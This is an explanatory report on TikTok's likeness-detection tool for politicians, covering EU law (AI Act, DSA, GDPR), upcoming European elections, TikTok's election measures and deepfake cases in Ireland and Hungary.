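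### Does a politician have to enrol on every platform?

A politician who wants alerts from both TikTok and YouTube has to enrol twice, because each company runs its own identity check and complaints process. A party with 40 candidates would need 80 face scans, plus somebody to watch two sets of alerts and search the other platforms.

Somebody can download the pensions video from TikTok and post it on YouTube, Instagram and X within minutes. If TikTok removes the original, the other three copies stay up until somebody finds them and reports them to each platform. An alert from one platform is therefore a good reason to search the others at once. The campaign should also save a copy of the video before reporting it, because it may need to show the other companies what to look for.

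The platforms may also reach different decisions about the same content. YouTube could block the lottery speech as an unauthorised likeness while TikTok leaves it up as satire, and the member's opponents could present either decision as proof of bias.

A shared enrolment would be hard to build. One company's software can't use face templates made by another's, so the platforms would have to exchange the selfies or use the same software. Some politicians would be glad to scan their face only once, but others might trust Google with a scan and not ByteDance, and separate enrolment lets them choose.

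The companies could instead share digital fingerprints of deepfakes they have already removed. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a video. YouTube could use it to look for copies of a clip TikTok had removed, without receiving anyone's face template. Sharing fingerprints would not help find new deepfakes, and it could spread mistakes. If TikTok wrongly removed a comedian's sketch and the other platforms removed it too without watching it, the comedian would have to appeal to each company separately.

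## What does European law require?

No European law explicitly requires TikTok to search for politicians' faces. The AI Act's deepfake rules apply to the people who make and use AI tools. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires TikTok to reduce risks to elections but mostly lets the company choose how. Data protection law, by contrast, limits the face searches that TikTok may run.

### The AI Act: who has to mark and label?

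The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin on different dates. Article 50, which covers transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. It places duties on companies that make AI systems and on people who use them professionally, but not on a platform that only hosts other people's videos. Kitson wrote in the week of the launch that the Act requires clear labels on synthetic content and "came into force on 2 August", but that is the date Article 50 began to apply.

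| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it, for systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | Makers | 2 August 2026 |
| The same, for systems already on the market | Makers | 2 December 2026 |
| Tell viewers that a deepfake is AI-made | Professional users | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for "high-risk" AI systems | Makers and professional users | 2 December 2027 |

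An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to the last of these dates, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the same reform gave makers of existing systems four more months to mark their output. That extension ended 12 days after TikTok announced its tool.

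The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies that offer AI systems in the EU to mark the images, video, sound and text these systems produce in a form software can read. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Under the fourth paragraph, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell viewers. A hidden watermark is not enough because viewers cannot see it.

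If a rival party's campaign team generated the pensions video, the party would have to label it, because it uses AI professionally. The examples of deepfakes in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include an AI video in which somebody resembling a politician gives a speech to an audience. The pensions video would count as a deepfake even if the party never meant to deceive anyone, because the test is how the video appears to its likely audience.

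If an unpaid supporter makes the same video at home and posts it on TikTok, the disclosure duty probably does not apply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* treats making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media as a personal activity, which falls outside the duty. The duty does apply to anyone who regularly earns money from such videos or acts on the party's behalf, but a campaign may find it hard to prove that an anonymous account belongs to either group.

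Even where the duty applies, it mostly constrains people who would have been fairly honest anyway. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. This is a serious threat to a political party or an advertising agency, but much less of one to a forger nobody can identify. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, so an old fake of the Italian member could circulate again in 2027 without a label.

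### What the AI Act means for TikTok

TikTok's duties depend on its role. When it hosts the pensions video, it is neither the maker nor the user of the AI system. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks and help people recognise AI-generated content, but do not require them to. TikTok's own rule that creators must label realistic AI content goes further than Article 50 because it also applies to the unpaid supporter.

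When TikTok offers its own AI tools, it must mark their output, as any other maker must. Article 50 also requires that software can detect the output as AI-generated, so the public checker TikTok launched in November is much easier to connect to the AI Act than the likeness tool is. TikTok may well have timed the checker for the December deadline.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, fills in the details of the law. Signing it is voluntary. For video, it asks makers for two layers of marking, signed data in the file and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough yet. Signatories also commit to offering a way to check for the marks, as Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signatories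 who publish deepfakes commit to adding an icon or label that people notice at once under normal conditions.

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is unconfirmed whether TikTok or ByteDance has signed. A company that does not sign has to prove its compliance another way and can expect more questions from the authorities. National authorities do most of the enforcing, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms, which could include TikTok's own generators.

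The marking duty could help the likeness tool more than the disclosure duty does. If other companies' generators mark their output, TikTok has a better chance of recognising a deepfake whose maker doesn't disclose using AI. Finished open-source AI systems must also mark their output, but developers who release only a model, for others to build into a system, are merely encouraged to do so. A capable forger can therefore start from such a model to make unmarked deepfakes.

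### The lighter rule for satire

Article 50 has a lighter rule for deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The maker still has to disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The comedian who put the Italian member and the finance minister in powdered wigs could probably use a small notice in the corner of the picture instead of interrupting the duet.

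The calm speech about paying pensions in lottery tickets is a harder case. Under the guidelines, content does not qualify if its nature is unclear to its audience, and its maker must consider viewers who are easier to mislead, such as children and the elderly. A realistic speech about pensions is likely to reach many pensioners. The satirist should therefore use an ordinary, prominent label, at least if the satire is part of their work.

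A labelled deepfake can still be unlawful. If the speech defamed the member, for example, she could take action under national law. The AI Act does not require TikTok to remove a deepfake just because it lacks a label.

### The DSA: a duty to reduce risks

The DSA comes closer to requiring a likeness tool. It has extra rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and TikTok has far more than that. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess at least once a year how their services might harm elections and public debate, among other things. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

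Article 35 lists measures that a platform can take, including one for deepfakes. The platform can make sure that fabricated or manipulated images, sound and video that seem authentic are prominently marked. This is broader than the AI Act's disclosure duty because it also covers a speech that somebody cut up with ordinary editing software, and because the platform adds or displays the marking. TikTok could choose other measures instead if it could show that they worked. The list does not include searching for enrolled politicians' faces.

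The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend, for example, clear labels on deepfakes, staff who know the local language and politics, contact with national authorities, and a plan for incidents shortly before a vote. They do not call for a tool that alerts politicians when their likeness appears. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that does not follow them should be ready to show that its own measures are equally effective.

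The DSA gives TikTok a strong reason to offer the tool but does not require it to. TikTok must explain to the Commission and to independent auditors how it deals with election risks, and a company that breaks the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Likeness Detection is an obvious measure for TikTok to cite. A sceptical auditor would ask how many deepfakes the tool finds and how quickly TikTok acts on reports, and the launch coverage gives neither figure.

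A government probably could not go further and require the search by law, at least in a general form. Article 8 of the DSA rules out a general obligation on platforms to monitor what people post or to look for signs of illegal activity. A national law that made TikTok check every upload for every candidate's face would very likely conflict with it.

Courts can still issue narrower orders. The Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek brought a case against Facebook, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice decided that a national court may order a platform to remove an illegal post together with identical and equivalent copies. The Italian member could ask a court for such an order against the pensions video, but the order would not cover a later deepfake with a different script.

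### Rights to report, to get reasons and to appeal

The DSA also gives rights to the person in a deepfake and to the person who posted it. They do not depend on enrolment.

- **Reporting.** Anyone can notify TikTok of content they consider illegal. TikTok must decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, but the DSA sets no deadline in hours.
- **Reasons.** If TikTok removes a post or makes it less visible, it must normally tell the uploader why.
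- **Complaint.** Either side can challenge the decision within TikTok for at least six months, and software alone may not decide the complaint.
- **Outside review.** Either side can then go to a certified dispute settlement body, whose decision does not bind TikTok, or to a court.

Whether a deepfake is illegal depends mainly on other laws, often national ones. In Italy, it has been a crime since October 2025 to unjustly harm someone by spreading a misleading AI-made likeness of them without their consent. The member could therefore report the pensions video both as illegal content and as a violation of TikTok's guidelines. It is unclear whether a report through the likeness tool counts as both, so a cautious press officer would also use TikTok's separate form for illegal content.

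Under the right to reasons, a European satirist whose sketch TikTok has dropped from the For You feed is entitled to an explanation without having to look for it in the analytics menu. The DSA also offers some protection against a minister's office that repeatedly reports satire. After a warning, TikTok must suspend for a reasonable time the handling of notices from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones.

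These procedures are much better at correcting a mistake than at preventing damage. If TikTok refuses on Saturday to remove the fake withdrawal and the candidate loses on Sunday, a successful complaint the following month will not help the candidate.

### The Commission's case on the Romanian election

The most important test of TikTok's election duties is still unfinished. On 17 December 2024, eleven days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. It suspected the company had failed to assess and reduce election risks properly. The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024) lists possible breaches of Articles 34 and 35. The evidence included declassified Romanian intelligence reports and TikTok's risk assessments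 from 2023 and 2024.

According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case concerns the manipulation of TikTok's recommendations by coordinated or automated accounts, and TikTok's handling of political advertising. These are not mainly deepfake problems, and Likeness Detection would do little to address either. For example, a network of fake accounts can push a candidate's genuine videos to millions of people without there being any deepfake for the tool to find.

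Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open in January 2026. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy". No decision has been confirmed since then. TikTok received preliminary findings under the DSA on 24 July 2026, but these concern the safety of children's accounts, not Romania, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

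*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) contrasted the slow enforcement work of analysing systemic risks with the political scramble after a crisis. Nearly two years later, that analysis has yet to produce a ruling on what TikTok should have done. Platforms preparing for 2027 can therefore use the text of Article 35 and the guidelines, but not a decision in this case, to judge whether their measures are sufficient.

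### The GDPR and an enrolled politician's face

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, but a face template is also biometric data because software has processed the face into a form that can single out one person. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies.

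For enrolled people, the natural exception is explicit consent, which requires that they know what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. The Italian member should be able to give it, since she can decline the face search and still use TikTok and report deepfakes by hand. Her consent covers only the purposes TikTok has named. Using her template to train better software would need separate permission, which YouTube asks for with a separate checkbox.

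The GDPR also covers some points that TikTok's announcements leave out. The company must tell the member how long it will keep her template, or at least how it decides. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Once she withdraws it, TikTok must stop the search and erase the template, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. But she has no simple way to check that TikTok has erased it. She may have some reason for doubt, because in 2025 Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises TikTok for the EU, fined the company 530 million euros, mainly over transfers of European users' data to China.

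### May TikTok scan everyone else?

People who never enrolled pose a harder problem. If a video shows the Italian member at a market with 30 shoppers behind her, the software may compute a template for every face it detects and compare all 31 with the enrolled ones to find her. The shoppers have not agreed to this, and some may be children.

According to its help page, YouTube relies on consent to process the data of people enrolled in its own tool, and on "legitimate interests" for people who are not enrolled. Under the GDPR, a company may process ordinary personal data if it has a legitimate reason that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh. But legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9, so YouTube can rely on them only if the face data of people who are not enrolled fall outside that article.

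There is a reasonable argument that European law allows a platform to scan the faces of bystanders, such as shoppers, when it searches for a member's likeness. Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, and the platform isn't trying to identify the bystanders. If the platform discards their data at once, as YouTube says it does, the intrusion is brief, and the member gets some protection against impersonation. Platforms also can't, in practice, ask everyone for consent, so a strict reading might prevent them from running any such search.

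However, the software has to measure a shopper's face in the same way as the politician's to establish that they are different people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discusses a similar case in its guidelines on video devices, in which a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have consented, but the board considers the system unlawful unless all the other guests it scans have consented too.

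A platform's legal position seems no better than the hotel's, since it scans far more people and they are less likely to notice. The board's guidelines do not bind the courts, which might give more weight to the instant deletion or to the public's interest in honest elections. For now, though, the objection looks stronger than YouTube's answer.

TikTok has not said which legal ground it relies on to scan the faces of people who have not enrolled. Scanning only AI-generated videos would affect fewer of these people, because many of the faces in such videos belong to nobody. Some would still belong to real people, such as when a forger alters only one person's lips in a real video and leaves the bystanders unchanged.

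Lawmakers could settle the question, because Article 9 also allows biometric searches when a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest and includes suitable safeguards. The EU or a national parliament could allow platforms to look for deepfakes of candidates during a campaign, provided they delete all other face data at once.

The AI Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems may also apply. They cover certain systems that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database, and it is debatable whether searching uploaded videos counts. If it does, the duties will start only in December 2027, when the election year is almost over.

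### Denmark's right to one's own likeness

TikTok's rules on ordinary posts are based on deception and harm, whereas Denmark has proposed a law based on consent. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that, under the draft law, nobody could make a realistic digital imitation of a person available to the public without that person's consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Caricature, satire, parody and pastiche would in principle remain allowed. The draft covers everyone, including foreign nationals and people who are not celebrities.

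Denmark would rely on the DSA to enforce the new right. An imitation without consent would be illegal content, which the person imitated could report to the platform. The Italian member could object even to a labelled AI video of her cooking risotto if she had not consented to it, at least where it was available in Denmark.

It is unconfirmed whether the law is in force. The draft gave a start date of 1 July 2026, but on 1 June the IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service for small businesses, still described the rules as proposed. A Danish candidate should check the official text before relying on the law.

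The NO FAKES Act, an American bill that YouTube supports, has a similar aim. A group of senators from both parties reintroduced it in April 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI deepfakes spread, Denmark plans to give individual citizens copyright ownership*, and there is no confirmation that Congress has passed it. The main difference is that Denmark can attach its right to reporting and appeal procedures that the DSA already provides, whereas the American bill has to create its own removal procedure for likenesses.

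Either law would make a likeness tool more useful, because a politician who found an unauthorised copy would no longer have to show that it misled anyone. But the person depicted would still have to find the copy first, and TikTok could still choose whether to help them look.

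## Which European elections are coming, and how is TikTok preparing?

The "European elections" in TikTok's announcement are national ones, since the next European Parliament election is in 2029. The table lists the EU countries that elect a parliament or president by popular vote between the tool's launch and the end of 2027. If no exact date is set, the table gives the period or deadline under the country's constitution or election law.

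| Country | Date or deadline | Office | Voting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 29 November 2026 | Parliament | Closed party lists for the lower house |
| Estonia | 7 March 2027 | Parliament | Open party lists |
| France | 11 or 18 April 2027, with a runoff 14 days later | President | Two rounds |
| Finland | 18 April 2027 | Parliament | Open party lists |
| Greece | By July 2027 | Parliament | Party lists, with bonus seats for the largest party |
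| Slovakia | September 2027 | Parliament | Party lists in one national constituency |
| Poland | Mid-October to mid-November 2027 | Parliament | Open lists for the lower house, single seats for the Senate |
| Slovenia | Autumn 2027 | President | Two rounds |
| Italy | By late December 2027 | Parliament | In 2022, a mix of single seats and party lists |

Any of the remaining parliamentary elections could be held early if the parliament is dissolved. The table leaves out Bulgaria's presidential election because the constitution required a first round by 22 November 2026, two days after the launch.

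Закон і Бізнес wrote on 22 November that nine EU countries would have election campaigns within the next 12 months, without naming them. The nine countries in the table match that count only if it includes Spain's vote a week later and Slovenia's presidential election. Italy could vote as late as December 2027, just outside the 12 months, but its campaign would have begun within that period. Regional and local elections would raise the number.

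The voting system affects who needs the tool. In a French runoff, the two candidates are the obvious targets, and both have large staffs. Finland's open lists make voters choose an individual, so candidates of the same party compete with each other for seats. A deepfake of a little-known Finnish candidate could therefore keep her from winning a seat even if it didn't hurt her party. Well over 2,000 people usually stand, and few have the following that TikTok may require.

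Outside the EU, Switzerland elects its parliament on 24 October 2027, and Montenegro is due to elect its own by mid-2027. Serbia is due to elect a president in spring 2027 and a parliament by the end of the year, unless it votes earlier. Candidates in these countries might also be able to enrol, since TikTok calls the launch global, but the Digital Services Act does not apply there.

### Did the Spanish election test the tool?

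Spain held a snap general election nine days after TikTok's announcement. The conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox defeated the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, according to PBS News' *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Pedro Sánchez* (2026). Turnout passed 78%, the highest since 1982, according to Inquisitr's *Spain's Sánchez concedes snap election to Feijóo as right nears majority* (2026). A hard-fought campaign with such high public interest would have been a demanding first test.

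No Spanish candidate is known to have used the tool, and few could have, since only a handful of creators reportedly had it at launch. Libertad Digital covered the launch without connecting it to the election.

If TikTok's identity check took five days, as YouTube's can, even a candidate who had immediate access and applied on Monday 23 November would have waited until Saturday 28 November. Coverage linked from Antena 3 Noticias' *Resultados Elecciones Generales 2026* (2026) shows that this was Spain's "day of reflection", when parties must stop campaigning. The search would have begun after the campaign ended, and might not have covered anything posted earlier. Spain's election is therefore not evidence for or against the tool.

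### Why enrolling late is risky

The French presidential election has the tightest timetable of the upcoming contests. If the first round is on 11 April, the runoff will be on 25 April, and campaigning will end at midnight on Friday 23 April. Any finalist who wants to use TikTok's Likeness Detection Tool will presumably have enrolled months earlier.

Candidates who lose the first round may be easier to overlook. Their endorsements can matter a great deal in the following two weeks, so a forger has good reason to fabricate one. If the third-placed candidate had not yet enrolled and applied on Monday 12 April, a five-day check would delay the search until Saturday 17 April, so it would cover only seven of the 12 days of campaigning between the rounds. If the same candidate had enrolled in January but sent the campaign staff home after losing, nobody would open the alerts, even though they would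 arrive on time.

Campaign silence rules make a late deepfake harder to answer. France bans electoral propaganda from the start of the day before the vote, Italy bans campaigning on the day before and on polling day, and Slovakia's silence period lasts 48 hours. An anonymous forger can ignore the ban, but a candidate has to consider whether a video denying the fake would break the law. Reporting the fake to TikTok is not campaigning, so the tool is still useful during the silence period. But it probably would not have detected the best-known fake from such a period, a sound recording that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election.

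Many people also vote before election day. Finland's advance voting within the country runs from 7 to 13 April, so a deepfake posted on 6 April could influence votes that people can't change afterwards. Estonians who vote online can replace their vote later, so a correction has some chance of working. A Finnish candidate should have the tool running by 7 April, which means applying in March at the latest.

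After Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, the country's media regulator, NMHH, observed that election periods force authorities, platforms and appeal bodies to react quickly. Politicians can easily avoid one delay by enrolling early.

### Political advertising and political accounts

The likeness tool adds to election measures that TikTok has used for years. The company has long banned paid political advertising because, according to TikTok (2025), such advertising does not suit a creative and authentic platform. The accounts of governments, politicians and political parties also may not earn money or raise funds on the platform.

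These account rules may help TikTok decide who counts as a politician for the likeness tool. If TikTok already classifies an account as a politician's, it could invite the owner to enrol without asking for further proof. It has not said whether it does this, and this method would not reach candidates without an account.

TikTok's most recent report under the EU's code on disinformation covers three national elections in the second half of 2025, and gives these results:

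| | Ireland (president) | Czechia (parliament) | Netherlands (parliament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertisements removed in the weeks before the vote | 2,134 | 1,092 | 2,113 |
| Videos removed under the rule on AI-generated and edited media | 36 | 17 | 324 |
| Visits to TikTok's election page | 111,131 | 78,337 | 337,472 |
| Covert influence networks found | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advertising figures could mean that people keep trying to buy political advertisements despite the ban, or that TikTok's checks catch many advertisements that merely touch on politics. They don't include the advertisements that got through. Views would be a better measure of the harm, but TikTok gives them for a different group, advertisements that broke its rules on misinformation about health, elections and other subjects. It removed 2,044 of these in the EU in the same half-year, after about 1.1 million views.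 Only 49 ran in Hungary, but they had 189,097 views, about a sixth of the total.

TikTok's ban on political advertising has been less unusual since autumn 2025, when other large platforms suspended such advertising in the EU in response to new transparency rules. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) describes the effects that the civil rights group Liberties monitored during Hungary's campaign. Parties that cannot buy advertisements have more reason to put effort into ordinary posts, as do people who want to damage them. The likeness tool could be useful here because it searches what users post, while the advertising ban affects only paid promotion.

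### How many AI-generated videos does TikTok remove during elections?

TikTok removed 19 times as many AI-generated or edited videos during the Dutch election as during the Czech one, although the Netherlands has less than twice as many people. Dutch users may have posted many more forbidden videos, or TikTok may have been much better at finding them there. TikTok does not report how many it missed, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

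The figures give some idea of the workload. If all 324 Dutch videos had shown enrolled politicians, the likeness tool would have added only a few hundred correct matches during the whole campaign, spread across many candidates. The real number of matches would be higher, because the tool also matches videos that don't break the rules. If TikTok was missing most of the forbidden videos, a tool that finds more of them could also multiply the reports its moderators have to assess.

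TikTok apparently still bans AI-generated endorsements by public figures, although its guidelines stopped mentioning them in 2025. The company's election announcement of October 2025 still listed them as forbidden, and the same March 2026 report also lists as forbidden any AI-generated content that falsely shows a public figure taking a position on a political issue. A politician who reports a fabricated speech would do well to cite this more detailed rule.

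Evidence from Bulgaria gives this advice some support. The research group BROD followed Facebook and TikTok during the parliamentary campaign of March and April 2026. BROD's *Vulnerabilities in information resilience during election campaigns on social media* found that content breaking the platforms' rules circulated freely until somebody reported it individually and cited those rules. TikTok says it removed more than 98% of videos that broke its integrity rules before anyone reported them. That doesn't contradict BROD's finding, because the figure covers only known violations. If BROD is right, a tool that finds a deepfake and sends a report straight to the safety staff addresses a weakness in enforcement, at least for those who enrol.

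### Election pages and fact-checkers

Before an election, TikTok opens an Election Centre in the app, a page with information about the vote and recognising misinformation. It directs people there from election-related videos, livestreams and searches. The Irish and Dutch pages had about two visits for every 100 inhabitants, and the Czech page had fewer than one, even though it opened a month before the vote. These figures include repeat visits, so even fewer people saw the pages. An Election Centre can tell voters how and when to vote, but it is unlikely to reach most people who see a particular deepfake.

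TikTok works with 13 fact-checking organisations in Europe, which cover at least one official language of every EU country. Reuters was its partner for the Irish election, Lead Stories for the Czech one and the German agency dpa for the Dutch one. If nobody can verify a claim in time, TikTok adds a warning label and stops recommending the video. This could help the Italian member when a fact-checker cannot disprove a fake on a Saturday night, because the video would reach far fewer people while the facts were unclear.

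Fact-checkers can examine only a small number of videos. In the second half of 2025, they checked 665 TikTok videos about the war in Ukraine, fewer than four a day. TikTok removed 78 of them and stopped recommending another 147. The checks were useful, since about a third led to action, but a campaign that produces dozens of suspicious videos a day would far exceed this pace.

### Covert influence networks

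TikTok also removes covert influence networks, which are groups of accounts that work together to sway public opinion while hiding who runs them. One network that TikTok removed in late 2025 had almost 1.2 million followers across only 35 accounts, which posed as news outlets. It operated from Ukraine and targeted Russians.

The zeros for the Irish, Czech and Dutch elections mean only that TikTok detected no such networks, and some may have gone undetected. TikTok can remove large numbers of simpler fake accounts. It deleted over 134,000 of them before Moldova's election in September 2025, according to Moldova Live's *TikTok in Moldova takes stock*.

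Hungary's election suggests that this work does not always succeed. In *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds*, Cesarini (2026) reports that researchers found hundreds of TikTok accounts with large audiences, all created in March 2026 and acting together, some of them using AI-generated characters. Cesarini, who chairs the board of the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, adds that accounts in such coordinated networks reappeared after TikTok removed them. The article compares elections in Hungary, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Malta, and finds that in all four the platforms mostly reacted after the event.

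The likeness tool could help somewhat with networks. If 40 new accounts all triggered alerts for the same politician within a week, TikTok would have good reason to examine them together. Accounts whose AI-generated characters resemble nobody in particular would not trigger these alerts.

### How many voters does TikTok reach?

About 178 million people in the EU used TikTok each month in the second half of 2025, up roughly 31% from the 135.9 million that Mobile Marketing Reads reported for October 2023. If every user is a separate person, TikTok reaches around two fifths of the EU's population. TikTok counts more than 200 million users across Europe as a whole.

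These totals are a poor measure of how many people get political news on TikTok. A monthly user may open the app only once, to watch a recipe, and some users are too young to vote. A campaign also needs to know the ages of TikTok's users, because a party that depends on pensioners' votes may have less to fear from a deepfake on TikTok than from a copy on Facebook. The member's pensions video might do most of its damage after someone downloads it and sends it to her older supporters.

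### Reactions to the tool

No politician or party is publicly known to have enrolled in the tool. The launch coverage quotes no government, party, election authority or independent researcher about it. Kitson writes that the tool "is seen as a crucial defensive measure" but does not say who sees it that way.

The silence is weak evidence that few politicians want the tool. Most of them may not have had access in the first two weeks, and a party has some reason to keep its enrolments private. If it announced that 12 of its 40 candidates had enrolled, a forger could work out that the other 28 were safer targets.

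In Spain, the public dispute over TikTok that month was about child safety. Sira Rego, the minister for youth and children, asked the data protection authority to suspend the platform over videos of child sexual abuse, Libertad Digital reported on 10 November. A government that wants to suspend TikTok is unlikely to urge its candidates to give the company a scan of their faces, even if the tool might help them.

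TikTok can promote the tool to parties directly. Before the Dutch election, it held workshops for political parties and met members of parliament. Before the Czech election, it was in contact with parties, regulators and the police. Similar meetings in Estonia, Finland and France early in 2027 would be an obvious opportunity to explain enrolment, particularly to smaller parties without a digital team.

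In July, before TikTok announced the tool, the researcher Cesarini asked platforms for more transparency in political advertising, better access to data, faster cooperation with authorities and clear benchmarks for judging whether a platform has done enough. Likeness Detection does not provide any of these by itself.

Limited access to data is a particular obstacle to testing the tool. TikTok lets academic researchers apply to study public posts, but it approved no applications connected with the Irish, Czech or Dutch elections in the second half of 2025. The company does not say how many it received, so the reason could be a lack of interest, refusals or both. Researchers who want to measure the tool's effect on the French election would need to apply well before April, and even then public posts would not show which politicians had enrolled or which videos had triggered an alert.

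## What have deepfakes done in recent elections?

Deepfakes have confused voters and forced campaigns to spend time on denials, but nobody has shown that one decided an election. In the best-documented recent cases, in Ireland, Hungary and the United States, the main target won. Targets usually heard about the most damaging fakes within hours, so they needed faster removal more than they needed alerts.

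### Ireland: the candidate who had not withdrawn

On the night of 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a video appeared on Facebook imitating the evening news on RTÉ, the public broadcaster. An AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the independent candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and an AI copy of Connolly confirmed it. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reports that a fabricated political correspondent then claimed that there would be no election and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president by default.

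An account called "RTÉ News AI" posted the video, and it is unclear who ran the account. The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). The Journal reported more than 160,000 views, but this probably covers several videos from the account. The Irish Post counted nearly 200,000 views for those videos. The fake also spread on YouTube and X.

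Connolly replied that she was "absolutely still a candidate" and asked people to report the video instead of sharing it. Her campaign reported it to the platforms and complained to the Electoral Commission. Meta removed the video after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it, according to The Irish Times, while the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* attributes the removal to concerns that the Electoral Commission raised. Both may be right, and in either case Meta seems to have acted because of outside pressure, although it told the Irish press that it typically removes deepfakes within seconds.

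Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Hungarian institute Political Capital, points out that her support had fallen from 44% in a poll on 21 October to 40% in one two days later. This is very weak evidence of harm, because a four-point difference between two polls of about 1,000 people each is within ordinary sampling error. The newspaper article the study cites for the lower figure also has a headline about Connolly extending her lead.

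A face search should have found this video easily if Connolly had enrolled, because it showed a clear AI copy of her face. An alert before midnight could have saved most of the 12 hours if somebody had been awake to open it and the platform had acted on the report. But TikTok's tool does not search Facebook, and YouTube did not begin opening its own tool to creators who earn money from their videos until the day the fake appeared.

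Searching for the newsreader's face might have been even more useful. Earlier videos from the same account, which The Irish Post says stayed online for days, showed AI copies of other RTÉ journalists claiming that more than half of all ballots had been spoilt. A search for Connolly's face could not have found videos that showed only journalists. If RTÉ's presenters had enrolled, as France Télévisions later agreed its presenters would on YouTube, the platform might have closed the account before it posted the fake withdrawal.

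There were deepfakes of Connolly on TikTok too. In one, she appears to say she loves "money, the banks, and Hamas". TikTok removed 36 videos around the Irish vote under its rule on AI-generated and edited media, but it is unclear whether this was one of them.

### Hungary: a governing party's AI campaign

Hungary elected its parliament on 12 April 2026 after what Demény and colleagues consider the largest wave of deepfakes by governmental actors in any EU country. The governing party, Fidesz, and allied groups made most of the deepfakes and mainly targeted Péter Magyar, leader of the opposition party Tisza.

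On 28 October 2025 Balázs Orbán, who ran the Fidesz campaign, posted a realistic AI video in which Magyar talked about cutting pensions. The statements had actually been made by other people associated with Tisza. The video got 500,000 views, and Magyar announced within a day that he would file a criminal complaint. The video closely resembles the invented speech about pensions that the Italian member of parliament had to report.

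Most of the other videos were more theatrical, and many had far larger audiences:

| AI video | Who appears in it | Views or plays | Would a search for Magyar's face find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon attacking Tisza's alleged policies | Cartoon figures | 28 million | Probably not |
| A "Tisza Santa Claus" with harmful gifts | A fictional character | 17 million | Probably not |
| Politicians break into a home to conscript a young man | Magyar and a party colleague | 10 million | Yes |
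| Ukraine's president spies on users of Tisza's app | Volodymyr Zelensky | 10 million | No |
| Magyar takes driving instructions from the head of the European Commission | Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen | 9.2 million | Yes |
| Magyar in a straitjacket | Magyar | 7.4 million | Yes |
| A soldier's execution while his daughter waits at home | Fictional people | 1.5 million on two pages | No |
| Magyar talks about cutting pensions | Magyar | 500,000 | Yes |

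These figures count plays rather than individual viewers. The advertisements for the Santa Claus video reached at least 1.9 million different users, in a country with 8.1 million registered voters. Paid promotion explains much of the reach. The National Resistance Movement, the pro-Fidesz group behind most of the large videos, had spent more than 1.5 million euros on Facebook and YouTube promotion since mid-June 2025, according to The Sun Malaysia's *AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*. Meta banned political advertising in the EU that October, but it often recognised these advertisements as political only after they had run. It classified the Santa Claus advertisements as political after their ten-day campaign had ended.

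A face search would have found Magyar in about half the videos in the table, but he would have learned little from it because his opponents published them under their own names and paid to spread them. He could have used the tool to quickly report copies on TikTok, but a moderator would then have had to decide whether a video showing a man in a straitjacket was political satire or a harmful deepfake.

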